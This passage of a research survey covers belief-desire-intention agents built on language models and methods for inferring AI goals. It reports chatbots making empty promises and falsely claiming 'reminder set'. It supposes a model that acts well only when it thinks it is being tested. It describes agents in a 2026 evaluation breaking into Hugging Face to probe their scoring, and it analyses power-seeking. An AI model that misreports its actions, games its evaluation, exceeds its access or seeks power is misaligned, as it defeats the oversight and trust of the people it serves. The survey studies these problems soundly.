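In the last run, six of the correct answers came in the first round, one in the second and none in the third. For comparison, the paper gives about 95% for people and about 30% for early agents based on GPT-4. Lawton and colleagues mainly blame unreliable web searches and poor choice of tools. For example, the agent often searched the web for data that were in a file it could have opened.

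These results don't show whether the BDI structure helped, because the same model never answered the questions without it. Lawton and colleagues propose such a comparison for their prompts as future work. Their main evidence that stored plans help is that the agent did much better on the Kipchoge question with them, answering 16.95 where the benchmark expected 17. But those plans came from the earlier run on the same 53 questions, so this is weak evidence that a plan made for one question helps with another.

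### Do engineers still need the mental categories?

Many builders of language-model agents don't use BDI concepts. Agiollo and Omicini call this trend "eliminativism", a term from the philosophy of mind for the view that beliefs and desires, as ordinarily understood, don't exist. They use it for the assumption that designers no longer need such categories once they have a capable model. They grant that omitting the categories may be quicker, and perhaps harmless in simple systems with few agents, but they think it undermines the engineering of larger systems.

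*The Cognitive Hourglass* (Ricci, Mariani and colleagues, 2024) compares the concepts of belief, desire and intention to the narrow neck of an hourglass. Many technologies may lie below the neck and many applications above it, but people understand, design and control agents through the concepts in the middle. If a delivery robot rings at the wrong flat, an engineer wants to know where it believed it was and which order it was serving. An agent written in AgentSpeak stores both, but if an agent keeps only a transcript, the engineer has to work them out from the text.

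Agiollo and Omicini sorted existing systems by whether machine learning serves an agent's beliefs, desires, intentions or actions. They searched five bibliographic databases and read the first five pages of results for each query. They also included systems whose designers never mention BDI, if their parts correspond to those of a BDI agent. For example, a text file where an agent records what it has learned about its surroundings counts as a belief base.

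Sorting the parts this way weakens the charge somewhat. If they correspond to beliefs and intentions, the designers have kept something that does a similar job under another name. The systems may still lack the rules that went with those categories. For example, a text file can contain contradictions, and a to-do list need not specify when the agent may drop an item.

One response is to write the missing relations down. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues, 2025) defines a vocabulary for recording which belief led to a desire, which desire an intention fulfils and when the agent held each of them. The paper also combines this vocabulary with language models to see whether it helps them detect inconsistencies. Like AgentSpeak's stack of plans, such a record could also distinguish a means from a side effect.

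### Promises that nothing supports

In Grant and colleagues' postulates, a rational agent intends an action only if it believes it can carry it out. Without such a rule, a chatbot that has no tools may promise "Sure, I'll remind you at 9 am", although it won't run again until the user writes.

Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, define an empty commitment as a promise to act after the current turn when nothing in the agent's tools or runtime can carry out the action. A turn covers everything the agent does before it hands control back to the user. A promise can be empty for three reasons:

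- The agent has no tool for the action, as when it promises an email but can't send one.
- It won't be running at the promised time and can't schedule anything.
- Someone else would have to act, and the agent can't pass on the request.

Whether a promise is empty depends only on how the agent is set up when it makes the promise, so an evaluator can detect an empty promise from a single reply, without waiting to see whether a promised reminder arrives. The evaluator also doesn't have to decide whether the model has intentions of its own. In Cohen and Levesque's theory, by contrast, whether an agent has a persistent goal depends partly on what it does later.

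Tang and colleagues count two other failures. One is a false claim, such as "Reminder set" when the agent has set no reminder. The other is an *unanchored* promise, where the agent has a suitable tool but doesn't call it in that turn.

The benchmark has 293 requests for reminders, monitoring, callbacks, later deliveries and memory across sessions. Tang and colleagues gave them to four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters: Gemma 4, Llama 3.1, Qwen3.5 and Ministral 3. The table shows how often the models failed when they acted as a general assistant and the prompt didn't mention what would persist after the turn.

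| Tools available | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| none | 45.9% |
| basic tools such as a clock, a calculator and document search | 32.8% |
| basic tools and a scheduler | 14.8% |
| basic tools and memory across sessions | 28.8% |
| basic tools and a way to refer requests to people | 23.7% |

Without tools, individual models failed in 35.5% to 59.7% of replies. GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model from OpenAI, failed in only 4.4%, mostly because it declined the requests or explained what the user could do instead. When it had a scheduler, it often asked a question before acting.

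Tang and colleagues write that every model still makes some promises without the necessary tool call. With a scheduler, the open-weight models omitted the call for 7.6% of the promises that needed one, not counting replies that mainly asked the user for details. The rate was 1.2% for GPT-6.1 Sol, but zero for Gemma.

They also tested three remedies on the open-weight models:

- **Stating the facts.** A short paragraph in the prompt told the model when it would run and what it would remember. Without tools, this reduced failures to 25.0%. With a scheduler, it made almost no difference.
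- **Giving instructions.** A longer prompt told the model to call the right tool or say that it couldn't help. Failures fell by 40.6 percentage points without tools, but by only 4.4 points with a scheduler. With the scheduler, the models also refused more requests that they could have carried out, by 8.8 points.
- **Checking replies.** A program flagged faulty replies and had the model rewrite them. Failures fell by 42.5 points without tools and 12.5 with a scheduler, where wrongful refusals rose by only 0.8 points. A rewritten reply no longer contains the false promise, but the user still has no reminder, because the rewriting never adds the missing tool call.

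The headline failure rate depends on the choice of requests. People rarely ask chatbots to do something later, and no request from the public chat logs passed the review. Slightly more than half of the requests came from templates that Tang and colleagues wrote. Without tools, the open-weight models failed in 51.7% of replies to the template-based requests and 26.2% of replies to requests from a collection of voice-assistant commands, averaged over a general assistant and a customer-support agent.

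GPT-6.1 Sol labelled all the replies, including its own. In a sample, human annotators agreed with 69% of the failures it reported. After allowing for false alarms, Tang and colleagues still estimated that the failure rate without tools was at least 31.5%. They used the same labelling method to choose which replies to rewrite, so its errors may also make rewriting look more effective than it is.

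The test is also far simpler than real use. Each request is a single turn in English, and the tools are mock-ups that return fixed results. A promise counts as anchored if the agent calls the right kind of tool, even if it sets a reminder for the wrong day. The benchmark therefore can't measure how often users would get what an agent promised.

### What a symbolic check can still prove

Suppose a model checker has shown that the AgentSpeak robot never rings at a flat while it believes the flat has asked for quiet. This proof can still hold after ChatBDI's translator is connected. If the checker allowed for every combination of incoming reports, true or false, it has already covered translated messages, which are also reports. It must also cover the plans that the translator gives the robot.

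But the proof doesn't cover the translation. Suppose the resident of flat 7 writes "no ringing at ours before ten, the baby's asleep", and the translator mistakenly stores `quiet(flat2, 10)` instead of `quiet(flat7, 10)`. Both are consistent with the robot's other beliefs, so a consistency check doesn't catch the mistake. The robot then rings at flat 7 at nine o'clock and still satisfies the property that the checker proved. The robot could read the stored belief back to the resident for confirmation, but a language model that translates it into English might hide the mistake.

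A symbolic filter, which can be a simple program, can reject a plan that contradicts a robot's stored beliefs. For example, it can reject a language model's plan to take the lift if the robot has stored that the lift is broken. The filter can do this only if the plan refers to the lift by the symbol that the filter uses. A plan such as "go up the usual way" would first have to be translated into such symbols.

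The Utah agent has the same difficulty when it uses formal reasoning. When text matching can't handle a condition, a language model translates the condition and the agent's beliefs into Prolog, a logic programming language, which then computes the answer. The answer follows from the model's program, but that program may not express the original condition. In practice, the agent rarely used this method, and the model often wrote programs that Prolog couldn't evaluate.

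If a language model also writes plans, a designer can repeat the check for each new plan. Alternatively, the designer can put the quiet-hours rule in the only code that can ring the bell. That code can then enforce the rule whatever plans the model writes, and it would also work in the second design. The remaining risk is that the code's list of quiet flats is wrong.

Less can be proved about NatBDI agents because their plan selection depends on an entailment model's judgement. A checker could cover every possible judgement, but it would have to treat every plan for the current goal as one that might run at any time.

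### Checks on adopting, executing and reconsidering an intention

Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, proposes using the life of an intention to decide where such checks belong. On his account, a language model may suggest beliefs and draft plans, but separate components decide what happens to them:

- An *adoption filter* decides whether a candidate goal becomes an intention, for example after a feasibility check or approval by a person.
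- An *execution monitor* watches for failed preconditions, unexpected sensor readings and conflicts with policy while the agent carries out the plan.
- A *reconsideration policy* specifies which events make the agent plan again, and how often.

His main example is an agent that looks after the electric power systems of a fleet of vehicles. When a battery overheats, a language model suggests a cause and a response. Other components check the suggestion against known faults and test it in a simulation. The agent may then reduce the vehicle's power, which is reversible, and refer the case to a person. If a check fails, the agent takes no action and alerts someone.

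Nowaczyk supports these checks with a design argument and an imagined system, so evidence that they work has to come from other research. The adoption filter has the most evidence. Tang and colleagues' checker tests whether a promise is feasible before the user sees it, and rewriting the flagged replies removed most failures when the models had no tools. But the checker acts on what the agent tells the user and doesn't decide which plan the agent adopts. The Utah agent has no comparable filter yet, but Lawton and colleagues plan to add a consistency check that runs before the agent commits to an intention.

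The Utah agent shows that an execution monitor can check each step, but not that doing so improves results. Its usual check can detect a missing value but not a wrong one, and wrong or missing search results were the most common cause of failure. A useful monitor would need an independent way to check the value, such as a second search or a plausible range for a marathon runner's speed.

The best evidence about reconsideration comes from the Tileworld experiments, which involved no language models. In Kinny and Georgeff's version, agents that took a long time to plan did better if they kept to their plans. That may also apply to agents that consult a language model before each decision, because these are often slow. ChatBDI, for example, took about eleven seconds on average to translate a message on a laptop. But the Tileworld agents rarely misunderstood their situation, whereas a language-model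 agent may be committed to a plan based on a mistranslated message. Such an agent might do better to reconsider its plan whenever a person corrects it, and otherwise to carry it out.

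## Inferring the beliefs and desires of trained AI systems

An engineer can find out why an AgentSpeak robot is waiting in its van by looking at its belief base and its stack of plans. A trained neural network has no such lists. Training adjusts its numerical weights until it performs well, and none of the weights is labelled as a "belief" or "desire". Anyone who wants to describe the system in those terms has to infer its beliefs and desires from its behaviour, the text it produces or its internal computations.

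One way to infer a system's beliefs and desires from its behaviour is Dennett's intentional stance, which treats the system as if it were a rational agent. The analyst works out which beliefs and desires would explain what the system has done so far, and predicts that it will act rationally on them. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. This helps us predict what bears will do as the climate changes, although we don't know what goes on in their heads. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, thinks the stance increasingly suits AI agents too. If an agent books the wrong flight, for example, even its operator asks what it was trying to do.

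The usual objection is that a useful description need not match anything inside the system. Suppose a delivery robot is programmed only to wait while a sensor shows that someone is at home and to deliver otherwise. It behaves as if it wanted to let the resident sleep and believed that deliveries are noisy, but its program contains nothing about noise or sleep. Some philosophers don't think this matters. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) quotes a definition by Goldstein and Lederman, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when assuming that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. But the mismatch can also make predictions fail. If the robot is told that the resident sleeps through anything, it will still wait, although the description predicts that it will deliver. The description was accurate only in the situations it was inferred from,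 but the analyst wanted it to predict behavior in new ones.

### Robots that wait for different reasons

Suppose two trained delivery robots both stay in their vans while the resident is asleep. One wants to deliver without waking her and believes it can't. The other doesn't want to deliver. Their behaviour so far is the same. If both robots then learn that the resident is away, the first delivers, because there is nobody to wake, and the second still waits.

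This test changes a belief and leaves the desires alone. It separates these two robots, but other combinations of belief and desire also lead a robot to wait:

| What the robot wants | What it believes | Told that she is away | Told that she sleeps through anything | Told that the street door is open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a silent delivery | delivering will wake her | delivers | delivers | waits |
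| no delivery | delivering will wake her | waits | waits | waits |
| a delivery, silent or not | the street door is locked | waits | waits | delivers |
| a delivery to an empty flat | she is at home | delivers | waits | waits |

An analyst needs all three tests to tell these four robots apart. The single-rule robot behaves like the one in the last row.

More tests would rule out more combinations, but some are very hard to rule out. A fifth robot might care about neither parcels nor sleep. It wants to pass its tests, and it believes the tester expects a delivery in exactly the cases where the first robot would make one. It will match the first row in every test and differ only when it believes nobody is testing it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) mentions this possibility as one reason monitoring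 behaviour may not be enough to establish that a system has the right goals.

The tests also depend on the robots believing what they hear. A robot that wants a silent delivery but distrusts the message will wait, just like the one that doesn't want to deliver.

### Levine's two views of an agent

To say how much an analyst can recover, one needs exact definitions of what there is to recover. Levine starts with a world whose state the agent can't see directly. At each step the agent receives an observation that depends on the state, and chooses an action that may change the state. Two definitions are common to both of his views:

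- The agent's **world-model** is a pair (p, T). The distribution p describes which states are likely at the start and which observations each state produces. The rule T gives the probability of each next state after a given state and action.
- The agent's **belief** at a given time is a probability distribution over the possible current states, based on everything it has observed and done.

An AI system's beliefs or desires can be wrong. A drone with the harmless goal of delivering a pizza will still set it down in traffic if its map labels a motorway as the customer's address.

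The agent updates its belief in two steps. Suppose that at nine the delivery robot assigns probability 0.6 to the resident being at home. According to its world-model, a third of the people at home at nine leave by half past and nobody returns, so it predicts a probability of 0.4 for half past nine. It then listens at the door and hears nothing. If it expects silence half the time when someone is at home and always when the flat is empty, Bayes's rule gives (0.4 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1) = 0.25.

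The two views differ in how they represent a goal. On the first, the agent is a **utility maximiser**. Its goal is a utility function, which assigns a number to every complete course of events, and it chooses the policy with the highest expected utility. Levine supports this view with a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If an agent can compare any two gambles, has no circular preferences (such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A), and satisfies two further conditions on how its preferences respond to probabilities, then it acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. An agent with circular preferences would pay for a series of trades that left it with what it started with and less money, so competition may favour agents that satisfy the conditions. Tarsney also assumes utility maximisation in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*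 (2025), but is sceptical of this sort of argument for it.

On the second view, which comes from theoretical neuroscience, the agent is an **active predictor**. Its goal is a probability distribution g over observations, which gives high probability to those it would like to receive. Levine's example is a creature whose distribution puts nearly everything on a body temperature of 37 °C. It finds cold surprising, and puts on a coat. Because exact Bayesian updating is often too expensive, this agent picks the best approximation from a limited family of beliefs. It prefers policies with a low score on the following measure:

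expected free energy = expected surprise − expected information

The surprise of an observation x is −log g(x), and the information is what the agent expects its observations to reveal about the hidden state. Suppose the robot's goal distribution gives 0.90 to a delivery without a complaint, 0.09 to no delivery and 0.01 to a delivery with a complaint. With natural logarithms, the surprises are about 0.11, 2.41 and 4.61. If we ignore the information term, the robot delivers whenever it thinks the probability of a complaint is below about 51%. A utility maximiser with log g as its utility would do the same.

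Because of the information term, an active predictor values information directly, whereas a utility maximiser in Levine's sense seeks it only when it might help with something else. The active predictor may listen at the resident's door even if nothing it could hear would change its next action. An observer who saw this couldn't be sure which view was correct, because a utility maximiser might have a utility function that rewards listening.

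### Recovering a world-model when the goal is known

Levine reports a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt on when behaviour reveals a world-model. The method is to change the agent's circumstances gradually and look for the point where its decision changes.

Suppose a robot values a delivery that doesn't wake the resident at 1, waiting at 0 and a delivery that wakes her at −c. If she is at home, the robot believes a delivery will wake her with probability p, so the expected utility of delivering is (1 − p) − pc, and the robot waits if p(1 + c) is greater than 1. If the robot is told that she is away with probability α, the chance of waking her falls to (1 − α)p, and the robot delivers once (1 − α)p(1 + c) is less than 1. If it switches from waiting to delivering when α passes 1/9, then p(1 + c) = 1.125. An analyst who knows that c is 0.25 can conclude that p is 0.9.

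If the analyst doesn't know c, they can't infer anything about p from the switch alone. A robot with p = 0.5 and c = 1.25 switches at the same point and makes the same choice at every other value of α. The first robot is nearly sure that it will wake the resident but doesn't much mind, while the second is unsure whether it will and minds five times as much. The analyst could try telling each robot the exact chance that a delivery will wake her. The first would then deliver if the chance was below 80%, and the second only if it was below about 44%. But this works only if both robots accept the figure, which is another assumption about their beliefs.

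The theorem generalises the case where the utility is known. It covers agents that learn which intervention is in force and respond to each one in a large family almost as well as possible. It applies to decision problems in which the agent's action affects its utility directly and doesn't change the circumstances that the utility depends on. For nearly all such problems, the agent's choices determine an approximate causal model of the part of the environment that matters to its utility. The model is exact if the agent always responds optimally. A later result by Richens, Everitt and David Abel covers agents that pursue sequences of goals. The error in the recovered model shrinks with the square root of the number of goals in the sequence, so making it ten times smaller takes sequences a hundred times as long.

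Levine's open problem asks how many trials are enough to recover the causal model to a given accuracy, and how this number depends on how far the agent falls short of optimal behaviour. The theorem assumes the analyst can learn the exact probability of each action under as many interventions as necessary. In practice, each trial yields a single action. If the robot delivers in eight out of ten trials, its true rate could easily be anywhere from about 45% to 97%. The problem still assumes a known utility. Levine notes that behaviour alone can't reveal both the goal and the world-model without further assumptions, since many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour. The theorem also leaves open whether the recovered model exists anywhere inside the agent.

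### Predicting behaviour in a new setting

Analysts usually have records of a system from only one setting, rather than from a large family of interventions, and want to predict what it will do in another. Bellot and colleagues work out how much analysts can infer from such records. They assume that the AI maximises expected utility according to some causal model, that the analyst can observe this utility, and that the model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the original setting. They call the AI *weakly predictable* in the new setting if the records rule out at least one decision there, and *strongly predictable* if they rule out all but one.

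Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here A and B. Each patient's blood pressure is at one of two levels. In the records, 40% of patients are at level 1. All of them recover with treatment B and half of them with treatment A. The AI now has to treat patients who also take a drug that fixes everyone's blood pressure at level 1. Treatment B looks like the obvious choice, but the records don't show how the other 60% of patients would respond if their blood pressure changed. Two models that agree perfectly with the records give opposite answers:

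| The AI's causal model | Recovery with A | Recovery with B | The AI chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 20% | 80% | B |
| Model 2 | 80% | 40% | A |

To rule out a treatment, the analyst has to show that its best case is worse than the other's worst case. In the best case for A, all of the other 60% of patients recover, and the recovery rate is 80%. In the worst case for B, none of them do, and the rate is 40%. B could therefore be 40 percentage points worse than A. By the same method, A could be 80 points worse than B, so the analyst can't rule out either. If 90% of the patients in the records had been at level 1, with the same recovery rates, B would achieve at least 90% and A at most 55%, and the analyst could predict that the AI would choose B. Predictions are safer when the new setting resembles what was common in the old one.

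Records from several settings narrow the range. But Bellot and colleagues prove that the records rule nothing out if the AI knows only that something about the patients has changed, and not how.

Uncertainty about what the AI wants widens the range again. The AI may have learned to pursue a proxy, a quantity that usually accompanied recovery in training. If at least 90% of recoveries also count as successes by the proxy, the possible shortfalls grow from 40 to 64 points and from 80 to 82. If the analyst knows nothing about how the proxy relates to recovery, any preference is possible.

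Some beliefs cannot be inferred from behaviour even in the original setting. One is whether the AI considers its decisions fair, in the sense that it would expect the same results for a patient if he had belonged to a different group. Bellot and colleagues show that behaviour can never rule out that the AI considers its decisions perfectly fair, or establish that it considers them even close to fair. More can be inferred about perceived harm. In the medical example, 40% of the original patients recover with A and 60% with B, so the AI must believe that between 0% and 40% of patients would recover with A but not with B.

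### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

These results assume that the system has a goal. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) make that assumption measurable in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. Following Dennett, they measure how much better an observer could predict a system's actions by supposing that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random.

In the simplest example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes one way or the other. The observer considers mice with every possible rate of success, from never getting the cheese to always getting it, and picks the rate that best predicts the actual mouse. The score is the average natural logarithm of the probability that this rate gives to the mouse's actions, minus the same figure for random guessing. A mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 − log 0.5, which is about 0.19.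 One that always goes to the cheese scores about 0.69, the highest possible value for a choice between two options. A mouse that moves at random scores zero, as does any system whose actions can't affect the goal.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its actions are just as predictable. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, and mention that one could add a minus sign for systems that do worse than chance. The score also depends only on behaviour in the setting where the observer measures it. The two waiting robots would therefore score the same as each other on every goal until somebody told them the resident was away.

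A low score may show a lack of skill rather than a lack of interest. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by comparing a model's performance with what it could have achieved:

goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (best possible with its abilities − random)

In one experiment, eight language models worked with simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. One task was to build the highest possible tower from two blocks, using measurements with a typical error of 10%. The models could repeat a measurement as often as they liked. A separate test, where the whole task was to measure one block, showed how accurately each model could measure. A model's score is the fraction of the possible improvement over random towers that it achieves. If random towers average 15 cm, and a model would average 17 cm using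 its full ability but actually averages 16 cm, it scores 0.5.

Everitt and colleagues ran each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks. Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness, often because they took fewer measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Prompting them to try harder helped only a little. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. The score also does not separate desires from beliefs. A model that stops after one measurement may not care enough about the tower, or it may believe that one measurement is enough, and the score counts both as a lack of goal-directedness.

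### Looking for beliefs inside the network

Arghal and colleagues tried to settle this kind of question by examining a model's internal computations. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, to move through simulated mazes one step at a time. The mazes were 7 to 15 squares on each side, and the model was given the whole maze as text.

They then trained a small second network, called a *probe*, to work out what each square contained from the model's internal activity alone. The probe classified about 70% of squares correctly. It usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but was less reliable about walls. Arghal and colleagues treat the resulting map as the model's belief about the maze, and compare its moves with the best moves on both maps:

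| Comparison | Share |
|---|---|
| Moves that are optimal in the real maze | about 87% |
| Moves that are optimal on the decoded map | 82.5% |
| Mistakes in the real maze that are optimal on the decoded map | 57.9% |

The last figure suggests that in more than half of its mistakes the model was heading sensibly for the goal, but its internal map of the maze was wrong. A purely behavioural test would count these as failures to pursue the goal. Some of the matches are presumably luck, though, since there are only four possible moves and often more than one is optimal. Overall, the real maze also predicts the model's moves slightly better than the decoded map does. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to the probe having to choose a single square for the goal when the model's representation is blurred.

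A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. Researchers can test for this by changing the internal activity and seeing whether the model's choices change. In preliminary experiments, Arghal and colleagues changed one layer at a time at the points where the map had been decoded with the probe, and this had no effect. The model's choices changed only when they altered all the layers together, at the description of the maze or just before the model's answer. They therefore regard the causal link between the map and the behaviour as unproved.

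One of Arghal and colleagues' behavioural tests resembles the problem of the waiting robots. They put a key in a maze with no door, so the key was useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its unnecessary moves took it towards the key. They suspect that it had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. This could mean that it wanted the key, or that it believed the key might help it reach the goal.

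*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether by behavioural or internal methods. The maze experiment partly supports this, because Arghal and colleagues chose the goal and then looked for signs of it. With a robot in a real building, an analyst would have to choose between "deliver the parcel", "deliver it before ten" and "do what the dispatcher says", and all three might predict its actions equally well. But this choice matters less if the analyst only wants to know what the robot will do when two of the descriptions predict different actions, because the analyst can test that.

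### Stated beliefs and actual choices

We can ask a language model what it believes, which we can't do with a bear, but the answer is useful only if it predicts what the model does. Suppose the delivery robot gives a 30% chance of waking the resident, and that, compared with waiting, waking the resident would be as bad for it as a quiet delivery would be good. It should then deliver. If it waits, it is acting as if the chance were at least 50%.

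*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* examines decisions of this type, where the model must act without knowing which of two states the world is in. It finds that the probabilities that models state are relatively good measures of the beliefs behind their actions, especially for highly capable models. This finding is encouraging, but it covers a narrow class of decisions.

Stated beliefs can guide actions without being coherent. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), which tests elicited beliefs on tasks such as judging heart disease, points out that someone can really hold beliefs that break the rules of probability. A robot might say that the resident is awake with probability 0.7 and asleep with probability 0.4, and always act on the first figure. An analyst who tested only for coherence would wrongly dismiss both answers.

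A model that answers the same question differently each time may have no settled belief to find. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) repeated questions that left no room for ambiguity or indifference. Frontier models rarely contradicted themselves, but models fine-tuned on narrow material often did, including on AI safety and on their own inner workings. Many of these were *model organisms*, which researchers train to have a particular trait in order to study it. The paper suggests that many common model organisms are broken. If so, a method for detecting beliefs may work on model organisms but not on ordinary models, or may fail on model organisms because they have no settled beliefs to detect.

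Repeating a question can't reveal every kind of instability. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) uses a guessing game in which the model secretly chooses an object, must keep to it, and answers yes-or-no questions about it. The model contradicts itself if it says that the object is an animal and later that it isn't alive. But it could also think of a dog, say that the object has four legs, and then switch to a cat without contradicting itself.

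In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and investigators had to infer the agents' aims from both their actions and their text. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in its *Brief independent investigation* (2026) that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the evaluation scored them, rather than to steal the answers. Either aim could explain the break-in. According to Levine, the goal of attacking the site came from another AI agent, not a person, and the investigators relied on readable transcripts of the agents' reasoning. The conclusion about motive is therefore reliable only to the extent that this written reasoning reflects what drove the agents.

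### What one can predict about power without knowing the goal

If an agent's goals are this hard to establish, predictions that hold for any goals would be useful. Some researchers argue that capable AI agents will tend to seek power because power is useful for nearly any goal. Tarsney examines how much of this claim we can prove when we know nothing about an agent's final goals.

He represents ignorance by a *random agent*, an expected-utility maximiser whose utility function comes from a lottery. The lottery must treat all outcomes alike, leave every utility function possible, and almost never produce an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. Each situation gives the agent a set of strategies, and each strategy leads to a probability distribution over final outcomes. The more such distributions an agent can bring about, the more power it has. Tarsney makes "more" precise in four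 ways and proves how a random agent will choose between two situations, S and T:

| T gives more power than S because | A random agent chooses T |
|---|---|
| T offers every distribution that S offers, and others too | more often than S |
| T extends the range of S in every direction | with probability 1 |
| the first condition holds after exchanging some outcomes for others | at least as often as S |
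| the second condition holds after exchanging some outcomes for others | more often than S |

A small case shows why the first condition makes the choice likely but not certain. Suppose S lets the agent bring about outcome 1 or 2, and T also allows outcome 3. If no two outcomes are equally good, the agent likes outcome 3 best with probability one third, in which case it chooses T. Otherwise S and T are equally good and it picks one at random. So it chooses T two thirds of the time.

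These results support some familiar predictions. An agent that survives can usually bring about whatever would have happened without it, as well as other outcomes, so survival gives it more power in the first sense. Free information also never removes an option. When T satisfies the second condition, the agent will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach T.

But real choices usually open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all situations by power can predict a random agent's choices in this way. For example, an agent might face ten possible outcomes and have two options. The first lets it rule out one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 25%, with the other nine sharing the rest equally.

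| Agent | Chance of a good outcome if it rules one out | Chance of a good outcome if it favours one |
|---|---|---|
| finds nine outcomes good and one bad | 100% | 92% |
| finds one outcome good and nine bad | 11% | 25% |

An agent that is easy to please takes the first option, and one that is hard to please takes the second. Ranking the options by how much power they give can't predict both choices, so the analyst needs to know something about the agent's goals.

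The prediction becomes stronger as the power an agent could gain approaches absolute power. An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome with certainty, so no agent would rather be in another situation. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney therefore expects his results to be more informative about an AI system that has a good chance of taking control of nearly everything than about one in a world with many competing powers, where seeking power is risky and requires giving up other things the agent might want.

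He doesn't claim that real AI systems have random goals. Training might reliably produce systems that dislike seeking power or that would use it well. His agents also know which situations their choices lead to, whereas a real system has to rely on its beliefs about where its choices lead. Suppose the delivery robot could get a master key to the building but thinks the key opens only the van. The value of power then gives the robot no reason to take the key.
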